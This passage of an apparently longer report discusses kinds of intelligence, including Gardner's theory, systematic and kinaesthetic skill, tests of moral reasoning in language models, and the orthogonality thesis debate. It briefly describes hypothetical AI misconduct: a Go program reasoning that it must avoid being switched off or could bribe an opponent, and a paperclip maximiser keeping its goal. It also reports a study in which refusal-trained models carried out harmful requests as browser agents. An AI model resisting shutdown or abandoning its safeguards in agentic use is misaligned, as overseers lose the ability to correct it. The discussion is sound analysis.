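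Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that speed of adaptation is a clear metric for SAI. It may be clear for a single task, once someone has chosen whether to measure it in hours, examples or energy. But combining results across many tasks requires deciding how much each task counts, and they leave open what makes a task useful or important.

A machine can have SAI without meeting definitions based on present ability, and the reverse is also possible. A machine that knew no trade but could learn any human job in a week, and then do it better than anyone, would have SAI on its first day, even though it would fail almost any test of what it could already do. A model that performs thousands of tasks well but can't learn anything after training would pass many of those tests but would not have SAI.

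## Systematic, kinaesthetic and other separate kinds of intelligence

One informal scheme divides intelligence into four kinds, which are systematic, kinaesthetic, moral and general. No standard psychological theory uses this list. General intelligence, in either of its senses, spans different abilities, so it doesn't belong alongside the other three as a separate kind.

People can be good or bad at long division, the violin and parking a car, but few would call each of these skills a kind of intelligence. To count as one, an ability should at least cover a range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and be separate from other abilities. Two abilities can be separate in people's scores, meaning that being good at one doesn't predict being good at the other. They can also be separate in mechanism, meaning that they depend on different parts of the mind or brain, so one can fail while the other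 still works. Abilities can correlate without sharing a single mechanism, as the rival explanations of g showed.

### Gardner's criteria and his list

The psychologist Howard Gardner made the best-known case for separate kinds of intelligence in his 1983 book *Frames of Mind*. In *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, Gardner and Moran (2006) define an intelligence as a biological and psychological potential to process information, which people can use to solve problems or create things that their culture values. A skill is a performance that depends partly on training and surroundings, so playing the violin would be a skill that draws on musical and bodily intelligence as well as years of lessons. Gardner wanted more than one all-purpose intelligence, but far fewer than the 120 components that J. P. Guilford proposed in 1967. He began with seven and later added the naturalist intelligence.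 Most of the examples in the right-hand column below come from the teaching guide *Multiple Intelligences*.

| Intelligence | What it deals with | People who show it |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | The meaning, order and sound of words | Poets and other writers |
| Logical-mathematical | Logical and numerical relations | Mathematicians, scientists |
| Musical | Pitch, rhythm and timbre | Composers, performers |
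| Spatial | Seeing accurately and transforming what one sees in the mind | Sailors, pilots, chess players |
| Bodily-kinaesthetic | Controlling the body and handling objects | Dancers, athletes, surgeons |
| Interpersonal | Other people and how they differ | Teachers, therapists, salespeople |
| Intrapersonal | One's own feelings | Novelists such as Proust |
| Naturalist | Differences among plants, animals and clouds | Field biologists |

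Gardner chose the intelligences in two stages. A candidate first had to involve solving and finding problems, and to matter in at least some cultures. He rejected the ability to recognise faces at this point because cultures don't seem to value it highly. The philosopher of education White (2008), in *Illusory Intelligences?*, replies that social life would hardly be possible without it. Gardner then judged the remaining candidates by eight criteria:

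- Brain damage can destroy the ability while sparing others, or spare it while destroying others.
- Some people have it to an exceptional degree, such as child prodigies, or savants who have one remarkable ability and are otherwise severely limited.
- It has a core operation, as telling pitches apart is for music.
- It develops along a path of its own, from infancy to expert performance.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
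- Psychological experiments support it, for example by showing that people can do two tasks at once without one disrupting the other.
- Scores on mental tests support it.
- People can express it in symbols, such as words, numbers or musical notation.

Gardner wrote in 1990 that he had accepted candidate intelligences that met all or most of the eight criteria, but *Frames of Mind* contains no procedure for weighing one criterion against another. He admitted in the book that choosing an intelligence was more like "an artistic judgment" than a scientific assessment. White concludes that the list rests on Gardner's own values, and complains that Gardner never explains why he used these criteria and not others. Gardner answered that science always begins with somebody's judgment.

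That is a good defence of how he arrived at the hypothesis, but it doesn't help two researchers who apply the criteria and get different lists. The personal intelligences show how much the criteria leave to judgement. By Gardner's own account, they have no symbols of their own, and the evidence for them was sparse on four other criteria. He included them anyway, chiefly because understanding oneself and other people is important in most societies.

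Brain damage is probably the most persuasive criterion, because it bears directly on mechanism. White objects that an injury shows only that the damaged tissue was necessary for the ability, and that the same tissue may serve many others. A blown fuse can darken the kitchen but not the bedroom, even though both use the same electricity. The evidence is better when one patient loses the first of two abilities but keeps the second, and another patient shows the reverse. Neuropsychologists have found such pairs of patients for recognising faces and recognising objects. By this criterion, there is a strong case for counting face recognition as a separate intelligence, although Gardner left it off his list.

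### Correlations between the intelligences

Visser tested the theory directly in *Beyond g*, which she published with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon in 2006. She gave 200 people two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences and a separate test of general cognitive ability. For most of the intelligences, at least one of the two tests did not depend on words. The scores tended to correlate positively, and a factor analysis found a large general factor. A test of mathematical reasoning and a classification task meant to measure naturalist intelligence had the highest loadings on that factor. Every purely cognitive test correlated significantly with general ability, but the musical tests, the bodily-kinaesthetic tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not.

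The exceptions are weaker evidence of independence than they may seem. With 200 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Random error in the tests also lowers measured correlations. Suppose that the true correlation between musical ability and general ability is 0.2, and that the tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 would mean no random error. The expected correlation between the scores is then 0.2 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.13, and the result would not be significant in more than half of studies this size.

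Gardner objects to the usual methods of testing. In *Multiple Intelligences in 2026* (Gardner, 2026), he accepts written tests for linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence, and perhaps for spatial intelligence, but thinks the others require richer settings. He and his colleagues assessed preschool children through activities such as movement and social play. Gardner and Moran also praise a Danish science park whose visitors can try some fifty games, including juggling and taking tunes apart. The objection is somewhat persuasive for the musical and bodily tests, but not for language, logic and spatial ability, where Gardner accepts written tests and the correlations with general ability are well established. Visser's evidence and a century of mental testing contradict his claim that strength in one of those three does not predict strength in the others.

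Gardner and Moran also reply that correlations may show how the intelligences work together. Some people, such as politicians, have a "searchlight" profile, with several intelligences of similar strength. Others, such as artists, have a "laser" profile, with one or two that dominate. But if correlations and their absence both fit the theory, neither can count as evidence for it.

The psychologist Lynn Waterhouse reviewed the wider evidence and found no published study that validated the theory. In *Multiple Intelligences, the Mozart Effect, and Emotional Intelligence*, Waterhouse (2006) argues that no such study is possible until Gardner specifies the components of each intelligence. Gardner and Moran reply that *Frames of Mind* draws on hundreds of empirical studies and that fields such as geology and evolutionary biology also advance by synthesis. They also cite research on 41 schools that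 reported benefits from using the theory. Waterhouse thinks enthusiasm for any new method could produce such benefits. Even a well-controlled trial would show only that the teaching worked. For example, explaining fractions with words, drawings and music might improve a school's results because pupils get three explanations instead of one, whether or not they have separate intelligences. Waterhouse complained in a rejoinder that Gardner and Moran had still offered no validating evidence.

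Geologists and biologists do synthesise, but they also say what would prove them wrong. Gardner has partly done this. He told his interviewer that he might merge musical and spatial intelligence if he became convinced that they were highly correlated, and that he would revise the theory if a central mechanism turned out to combine the intelligences routinely. He doesn't say how high the correlation would have to be.

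The dispute is also partly about the word "intelligence". Gardner concedes that if he had written about "multiple talents", even his critics would have agreed and dropped the subject. As it is, they can say that an ability that correlates with general ability isn't separate, and that one that doesn't correlate isn't intelligence. A fair test needs a criterion for intelligence that doesn't depend on these correlations. One candidate is the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea, cited by White, that intelligent action adapts its means flexibly to a goal. But this allows as many kinds of intelligence as there are human goals, so it can't justify limiting the number to eight.

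### Sternberg's three parts

The psychologist Robert Sternberg divides intelligence by how people use it. Analytical intelligence is for judging and comparing, creative intelligence is for producing something new, and practical intelligence is for dealing with everyday situations. Gardner considers this theory compatible with his own. In his example, a person can use linguistic intelligence to analyse a poem, to write one or to choose a greeting card.

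Sternberg's parts of intelligence overlap in most real tasks. Someone who mends a leaking roof with whatever is in the garage has to work out where the water gets in, think of a new use for old materials and finish before it rains. It is therefore easier to defend the parts as aspects of a performance than as separate abilities. Sternberg tried to measure practical intelligence by asking people how they would handle problems at work. Critics such as Linda Gottfredson have argued that his evidence does not show that practical intelligence is independent of g.

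### Systematic intelligence

Systematic intelligence is skill at explicit, rule-governed, step-by-step reasoning, as in logic, mathematics and programming. The term is not established in psychology. Systematic intelligence resembles Gardner's logical-mathematical intelligence but also covers non-mathematical rule-governed work, such as applying a tax code or finding a fault in a circuit by ruling out one component at a time.

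"Systemising" sounds similar to systematic intelligence, but it is the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's term for the drive to analyse or build systems that follow rules. He measures it with a questionnaire about people's interests and habits, so someone who memorises railway timetables may score high and still be unable to follow a proof.

The term "systematicity" comes from the philosophy of language and mind. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the ability to understand some sentences brings with it the ability to understand others made of the same parts. For example, anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Nearly every speaker can do this, including people who are very bad at logic. Systematicity is a feature of how a mind combines ideas, so it differs from systematic intelligence, which is a skill that people have to different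 degrees.

Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that neural networks could explain systematicity. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested some networks by teaching them simple commands, such as "walk twice" and "run and look left". The networks learned "jump" only on its own, and when then asked for combinations such as "jump twice", they got about 1 per cent right. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained another network on a long series of small invented languages, which gave it constant practice at using new words in new combinations. On a similar task, this network and human volunteers both got about four in five answers right. Evidently not all neural networks have the limitation found in 2018, and the volunteers weren't perfectly systematic either.

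How well a system follows rules depends partly on how long it has to follow them. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models (language models that work through a problem at length before answering) on puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of discs grew. Giving the models the procedure for solving the puzzle made little difference.

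The length of the solution alone could explain much of this apparent failure to follow a known rule. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 moves for eight discs and 1,023 for ten. A solver with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each move right would complete the eight-disc puzzle 77 per cent of the time and the ten-disc puzzle 36 per cent of the time, despite having the same grasp of the rule in both. Critics also noted that the longest answers came close to the models' output limits, and that some versions of another puzzle in the study had no solution. The models are now out of date, so the result is more useful as a warning about how to test systematic intelligence than as a description of current systems.

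Mathematics also requires a solver to choose which steps to take. A pocket calculator does arithmetic without mistakes but can't choose which calculation would help. A proof-checking program can confirm that every line of a proof follows from earlier ones, which is much easier than finding the proof. Finding proofs is therefore better evidence of systematic intelligence than calculating or checking. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new and the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so looking up the answers would not have been enough.

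A machine's systematic intelligence can be very high by human standards. It is less clear that this is a separate kind of intelligence in machines, because language models' scores on different benchmarks share a general factor.

### Kinaesthetic intelligence

Kinaesthetic intelligence is skill at controlling a body and handling objects. Strength, speed and suppleness affect what a body can do, but they are not part of this intelligence. *Fighting human hubris* (Hoffmann, 2023) makes a similar point about the senses, that a dog's excellent nose doesn't make it intelligent. Kinaesthetic intelligence depends on how well an agent uses its body when circumstances change. A waiter who shifts his grip as a guest takes a glass from his tray shows more of it than a machine that lifts a much heavier load along a fixed path.

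A surgeon is a harder case than a waiter, because an operation requires knowledge and judgment as well as dexterity. Gardner's theory allows one occupation to draw on several intelligences, so surgery doesn't have to be purely kinaesthetic. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A surgeon with a hand injury can still tell a colleague where to cut, while a dexterous beginner may not know where to cut. Surgeons also operate through robots, using a console to control instruments inside the patient. The "body" in the definition therefore has to include tools that an agent controls, at least when the agent can sense and correct what they do.

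In an octopus, it is less obvious whether the skill belongs to the brain or the arms. Hoffmann notes that most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which can taste, touch and move without direction from the brain. To test whether the brain can also control the arms, researchers built a transparent maze in which an octopus had to reach for food through a section above the water. The arm's chemical sensors could not guide it there, so the octopus had to direct the arm by sight, and most of the octopuses succeeded.

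The maze is a good reason to credit the skill to the whole animal. An arm can adjust its own grip, much as a person's spinal cord can pull a hand away from a hot pan, but the octopus used its eyes to guide the arm to a place it could not find alone. Hoffmann counts the octopus's control of its body as a high point of its intelligence. Its ancestors lost their shells, which allowed an enormous range of movements but made the body much harder to coordinate. Controlling eight soft arms may be intelligent, unlike merely being soft enough to squeeze through a small hole.

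A chess program without a body has no kinaesthetic intelligence, however well it plays. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a person sat at the board and moved the pieces for it. This didn't make Deep Blue worse at chess, since a human player who dictated every move would be as good as one who moved the pieces. It is also doubtful that a chess program has the spatial intelligence the teaching guide attributes to chess players, since a program can represent the board as a list of numbers and search through possible moves.

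Attaching an arm to a chess program would not be enough to give it kinaesthetic intelligence. In July 2022 a chess-playing robot in Moscow seized and broke a seven-year-old opponent's finger after he reached for the board too soon. The robot could put a piece on the right square, but it could not tell a finger from a chess piece or adapt when the boy did something unexpected.

### Moravec's paradox

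In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation, which became known as Moravec's paradox, seems paradoxical only if we judge a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes us. Most people find algebra harder than picking up a cup, but picking up a cup involves locating it, judging its weight and adjusting the grip before it slips.

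Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make those abilities efficient and largely unconscious. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and with effort. Another explanation is a lack of data. Developers could train language models on a huge amount of existing text, but there is no comparable record of the forces people apply with their fingers when they tie their shoes. If lack of data is the main obstacle, the gap should shrink as companies collect more from robots and simulations.

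The paradox is easy to overstate because it rests on selected examples. Adding two and three is easy for both people and computers, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both. Recognising objects in photographs was once a standard example of a task that toddlers could do and machines could not, but neural networks have since become very good at it.

Robots have improved most visibly where the task and the surroundings hardly change. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts. The robots did one job at one kind of workstation. In Gardner's terms, they had a skill, but to show broad kinaesthetic intelligence they would also have to manage jobs nobody had prepared them for, such as clearing out a cluttered garage.

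### Whether know-how is knowledge

A language model can explain how to ride a bicycle without being able to ride one. Whether it lacks knowledge or only the ability to apply it depends on a dispute that Ryle began in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true, and argued that the first does not reduce to the second. In his view, a person must be able to do some things intelligently without first considering a true statement about how to do them. Considering a statement is itself something one can do intelligently or stupidly, so if every intelligent act required considering a statement first, that would require considering another statement, and so on without end.

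Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view in 2001. They noted that "knowing how" resembles phrases such as "knowing where" and "knowing when". Someone who knows where the station is knows, of some place, that the station is there. By analogy, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride one. In another of their examples, a master pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play the piano, so knowing how to do something can't be the same as being able to do it.

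Stanley and Williamson's account seems to imply that anyone who points at a cyclist and thinks "that is a way for me to ride" knows how to ride. To avoid this, they require the learner to think of the way of riding practically, in the manner that guides action. Their opponents say that this is Ryle's ability under another name. Memory research also supports some distinction between skill and knowledge of facts. In the 1950s and 1960s Brenda Milner studied a patient, known as H.M., who could not form new conscious memories after brain surgery. Over several days he became better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he did not remember practising. Stanley and Williamson could reply that he had knowledge he could not put into words.

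On both views, kinaesthetic intelligence takes more than instructions. On Ryle's view, the language model lacks know-how because it can't ride a bicycle. On Stanley and Williamson's, it may know many facts about cycling, but it lacks the kind of knowledge of a way to ride that could guide a body. The two views would differ more over the pianist who has lost her arms. Ryle's followers may say that she has lost some of her know-how, or that she would still have the ability if she had her arms.

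### Typologies written for machines

Gardner and Sternberg began with what people can do. Some writers on AI have tried to include minds that aren't human, and they use their categories to answer different questions.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Pearce (2012) argues that faster computers may not produce superintelligence in the fullest sense. He contrasts the "narrow-spectrum" superintelligence of digital computers with a "full-spectrum" kind that he expects from genetically enhanced humans. (Rosenbloom also uses "full-spectrum", but for a level of intelligence that a machine might reach.) The blog Qualia Computing reproduces Pearce's six requirements for a full-spectrum mind. It must bind separate processes into a unified experience, have a self, understand other minds, tell the important from the trivial, and solve problems in many states of consciousness, including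 dreams. The sixth requirement is the rule-following, mathematical and linguistic ability that IQ tests measure, which is close to systematic intelligence. Pearce calls this ability "autistic" intelligence, a misleading label because autistic people's abilities vary widely and many find such tests hard.

The six items on Pearce's list are not separate kinds of intelligence. Pearce thinks intelligent agency is impossible without a unified simulation of the world, so his first item is a precondition for the rest. His fifth includes logical reasoning in ordinary waking life, which overlaps with the sixth. The list works better as a set of requirements, since requirements can overlap.

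Pearce thought that faster digital computers would clearly improve only the last ability. He was probably too pessimistic about social understanding, at least as measured by performance. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on several tests of reasoning about false beliefs and indirect requests, though it struggled to recognise social blunders. Pearce could answer that a system can pass such tests without simulating another mind in its own experience. The disagreement is then about whether social intelligence requires consciousness, which behavioural tests cannot settle.

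*A Taxonomy of Minds*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium, is a list of twenty-nine entries meant to help people imagine minds superior to their own, among animals, machines and possible aliens. The entries include a very fast human mind, a logic machine without emotion, a hive of smaller minds, a mind that can create a greater one and a mind that runs on a quantum computer. Kelly admits that they are in no order and may contradict one another. They also sort minds by speed, composition, purpose and material at once, so a fast hive mind running on quantum computers could belong to at least three categories.

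The principle behind Kelly's list is that a mind gets better at some things by getting worse at others. Where this is true, it gives a reason to expect different kinds of mind, not just better and worse ones. For example, a robot with a small battery may have to choose between thinking longer and moving sooner. But a developer with more money can sometimes improve both by using a larger computer, so even if systems of the same size face a trade-off, a larger system may be better than a smaller one at both.

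In *Kinds of Minds*, J. Storrs Hall uses Greek prefixes to name stages of AI development, from "hypohuman" for most AI that existed when he was writing to "hyperhuman" for something like superintelligence. The names indicate roughly how advanced a machine is but not what it is good at, so a hypohuman machine could still be excellent at algebra.

One can also sort systems by the conditions under which they remain competent. Some carry out fixed tasks, some solve problems in unfamiliar settings, and some can also judge their own reliability and keep learning over long periods. Each level includes the abilities of those below it. This scheme is useful for thinking about risks, because a system that can't keep track of what it has already done is unlikely to carry out a plan lasting months, however good it is at mathematics. Systematic and kinaesthetic intelligence can each appear at any level.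 For example, a factory robot has a fixed bodily skill, while a dancer who adapts to a new partner and improves for years has a much broader one.

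## Moral intelligence and the goals of a superintelligent agent

Moral intelligence, the remaining item in the informal list of four, is skill at recognising and reasoning about what is right. People who use the phrase disagree about whether it also includes being motivated to do what is right. The answer affects what would count as a test of moral intelligence in a machine, and whether we should expect a very intelligent machine to be good.

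### Noticing, reasoning and being moved

Acting well for moral reasons takes three abilities. A nurse, for example, has to notice that a patient who says he is fine is frightened. She has to work out whether telling his family would help him or betray his confidence. Then she has to be motivated to act on her conclusion, even if that means staying an hour after her shift.

A skilled fraudster can have the first two abilities without the third. Suppose he sells worthless investments to retired people. He notices sooner than most people who is lonely and who feels guilty about saying no. He understands ethics well enough to explain why his scheme is wrong, and he would see through another swindler's excuses. He uses all this to choose his victims and win their trust, so studying moral philosophy would probably make him better at fraud.

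People can also have some of these abilities without the others. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn reasons that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, because helping him amounts to stealing from his owner. Huck's reasoning follows the bad morality he grew up with, but he can't bring himself to hand Jim over because Jim is his friend. In a 2010 experiment, Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to offenders with psychopathy, other offenders and healthy people, and the three groups made similar judgements. The sample was small, but the result suggests that someone can tell right from wrong about as well as other people do and care much less about it.

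Noticing and reasoning are useful for almost any goal, including a fraudster's, but being moved helps determine which goals a person has.

AI researchers usually use the term "moral competence", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for identifying and evaluating moral considerations and judging appropriately, and reserves "moral agency" for the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. By those definitions, the fraudster has moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) follows Julia Haas and colleagues, who distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is the capacity to give them for the right reasons. Haas and colleagues warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning but has no stable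 commitments.

### Why Gardner left moral intelligence off his list

Gardner considered adding a moral intelligence in his 1999 book *Intelligence Reframed* and decided against it. He held that an intelligence is morally neutral because it is only a potential to process information. Goethe and the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels both had great command of German but used it for very different ends. Gardner also thought that calling someone moral describes their character, their will and the kind of person they have become. He allowed that people might differ in how well they recognise and reason about moral questions, but didn't think this ability captured what we admire in a moral person.

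These reasons apply mainly to being moved. Noticing that a patient is frightened, or seeing that two duties conflict, involves processing information. A better reason to leave those abilities off the list is that they may not be separate from others already on it. Noticing what matters to people draws heavily on what Gardner calls interpersonal intelligence, and working through a conflict of duties draws on the same skills as other careful reasoning.

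### Tests of moral reasoning in language models

Most recent tests measure noticing, reasoning or both. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, but its experiments measured written answers. Six language models and a group of ordinary people read twelve short scenarios. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information they would want. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs.

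On scenarios from published datasets, four of the six models identified relevant features better than people did, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five questions. GPT-4o was the best at identifying features, and would win an estimated 58 per cent of comparisons with a human answer.

For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared twelve new scenarios without morally loaded language and with the relevant facts hidden among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and would win about 41 per cent of comparisons with them. The models still matched people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions, so their weakness was in identifying the relevant facts. Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any question.

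The researchers used the best human answer they had for each scenario but took each model's first answer. This favoured the humans in both experiments, so it can't explain why the models did worse in the second. But each experiment had only twelve scenarios, so the choice of scenarios could account for part of the change.

Some of the same researchers later reached a more favourable verdict with a much larger test. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 scenarios, with and without distractions. The distractions were short emotional stories, irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories. Software compared the meaning of the lists each model made with and without them. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same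 in all eight models.

This method doesn't need humans or another AI to judge the answers, but it measures consistency rather than correctness. A model that overlooked the same broken promise with and without distractions would get a perfect score. The researchers rely on earlier studies to show that models do well on the versions without distractions.

Shaw and colleagues found that emotional distractions could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. This appears to conflict with the result of the 2026 test, which used stories from the same study. Both findings can be true if a model still detects the same features but weighs them differently after a sad passage. A person in a bad mood can also see all the facts but judge them more harshly.

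*MoReBench* (2025) tests written moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas in which the model either advises a person or decides what to do itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the reasoning, such as whether it identifies a particular consideration or explains how two considerations interact. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (very harmful to the answer) to +3 (essential). Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets. Essays by experts who argued for opposite conclusions got similar scores, which suggests that the criteria don't favour one side. Models' scores on mathematics, programming and science tests did not predict how well they reasoned about these dilemmas, which is some evidence against the general factor in AI benchmarks extending to moral reasoning.

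*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that thirteen models averaged 70.9 out of 100 on the public half of the dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar argue that such scores underestimate the models, because an essay that concentrates on the main issue will leave out many considerations that its author knows about. So they gave the models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria for a good analysis. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers' lists contained. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After AI models rewrote these criteria, the average score rose to 89.3.

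Their results show that the models know more than they put in their essays, but are weaker evidence of good judgement. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' points in its lists, more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its essays scored 54 and Gemini's 72. A list that mentions honesty, privacy and the effect on the family will cover part of almost any dilemma, so writing one may take little insight. The rewritten criteria have a similar problem, because the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89 on them and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 90. Zhu and Lazar accept that this kind of test can't show whether a recommendation follows logically from the considerations before it.

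| Test | What the models did | Ability tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues, 2025 | Analysed 24 scenarios | Noticing and reasoning | Three of six were worse than people at noticing in cluttered scenarios |
| *MoReBench*, 2025 | Wrote analyses of dilemmas | Noticing and reasoning | Average of about 71 out of 100 |
| Zhu and Lazar, 2026 | Listed what a good analysis should cover | Mainly noticing | Leading models covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points |
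| Kilov and colleagues, 2026 | Listed relevant features despite distractions | Noticing | Content stayed stable in all eight models |

None of these tests measures whether moral conclusions move a model to act. The fraudster could do well on all four. To test the third ability, researchers would have to watch what a model does when wrongdoing would help it with a task, preferably when nothing suggests that ethics is being tested. In one of the existing tests of conduct, Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation often carried them out when operating a web browser.

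Good conduct would not prove that a superintelligent agent has good goals. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. His customers can't tell from his prices whether he cares about fairness, and they may find out only when cheating becomes profitable.

### The orthogonality thesis

The possibility that a machine could understand ethics without being motivated by it is central to a well-known argument about the danger of superintelligence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, like those of a graph. An agent's position on one doesn't restrict its position on the other, so an agent of "more or less" any intelligence could have "more or less" any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental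 goal is something it wants as a means to another goal, as a person wants a bus ticket in order to travel.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on an island and making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom includes the words "more or less" to allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

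Bostrom's thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, learning moral truths would not be enough to change what an agent does. But Bostrom denies that his thesis depends on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom also considers the possibility that some moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them. He replies that an agent could still be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty such understanding requires.

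Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit considered such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

The thesis is about which agents are possible and doesn't predict which ones people will build. *arguing orthogonality published form*, a summary of a paper defending a narrower version of the thesis, begins with AIXI, a theoretical design that can pursue any reward it is given. It then argues that people who could build a human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals, and could do the same with any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly.

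### The charge of equivocation

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who use the thesis to show that AI threatens humanity rely on two meanings of "intelligence". An existential risk, as they use the phrase, is a risk of developments so bad that they could lead to human extinction. They reconstruct the standard argument as two premises and a conclusion:

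1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it. (They call this the singularity claim.)
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as one that far exceeds people in virtually all domains, so Müller and Cannon say that the singularity claim is about general intelligence. They mean a mind with the breadth of ours, including our ability to reflect on our goals, and much more ability. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which takes a goal as given and looks for ways to reach it. They think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but if the senses differ, the conclusion doesn't follow.

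They argue that if the thesis relies on the fact that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, it would apply to only one part of a superintelligent mind. The part that reflects on goals might still restrict which goals the whole mind could keep.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, beginning with general intelligence. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing and stop. People do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so a mind that exceeds ours in every domain could presumably do the same. If it could, they think, we have no reason to believe that it would keep whatever goal it started with.

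Using instrumental intelligence throughout creates a different problem. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go better than people do, but it is no threat to humanity because it can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare AlphaGo to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and the dangerous program to a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can think this broadly wouldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

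Their other attempt at repair keeps general intelligence and adds one of two assumptions. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so a superintelligence would discover nothing by reflecting on its goals. That would save the orthogonality thesis, but they say that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption. The second is that a superintelligence might see that its goals are wrong but have no motivation to change them. They accept that this may be possible, but want an argument that such insight can exist without motivation. They also think anyone who assumed it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

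They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument of this kind, but not that AI is safe. They accept that a purely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the standard argument. A mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, he begins with four possibilities that Müller and Cannon had raised and rejected. Each would explain how a superintelligent machine might keep a terrible goal:

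- It is unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström rules this out by definition, since people can reflect on theirs and a superintelligence can do whatever people can do intellectually.
- It is able to reflect on its goals but doesn't. He thinks it would constantly reflect on its instrumental goals, because planning requires that. How often it would reflect on its final goals is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design.
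- It reflects on its final goals but never revises them. He thinks this is nearly right, apart from some unusual situations.
- It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones. He rules this out too, because in AI a system's goals are whatever it acts to achieve.

His defence of the third possibility uses the best-known example in this literature, a superintelligent AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Suppose it considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare the two, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. It therefore chooses whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has.

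A person might similarly refuse a pill that would make him perfectly content but stop him from loving his children. He can predict that he wouldn't regret taking it, but he decides by what he cares about now, and by that standard taking it would be a disaster.

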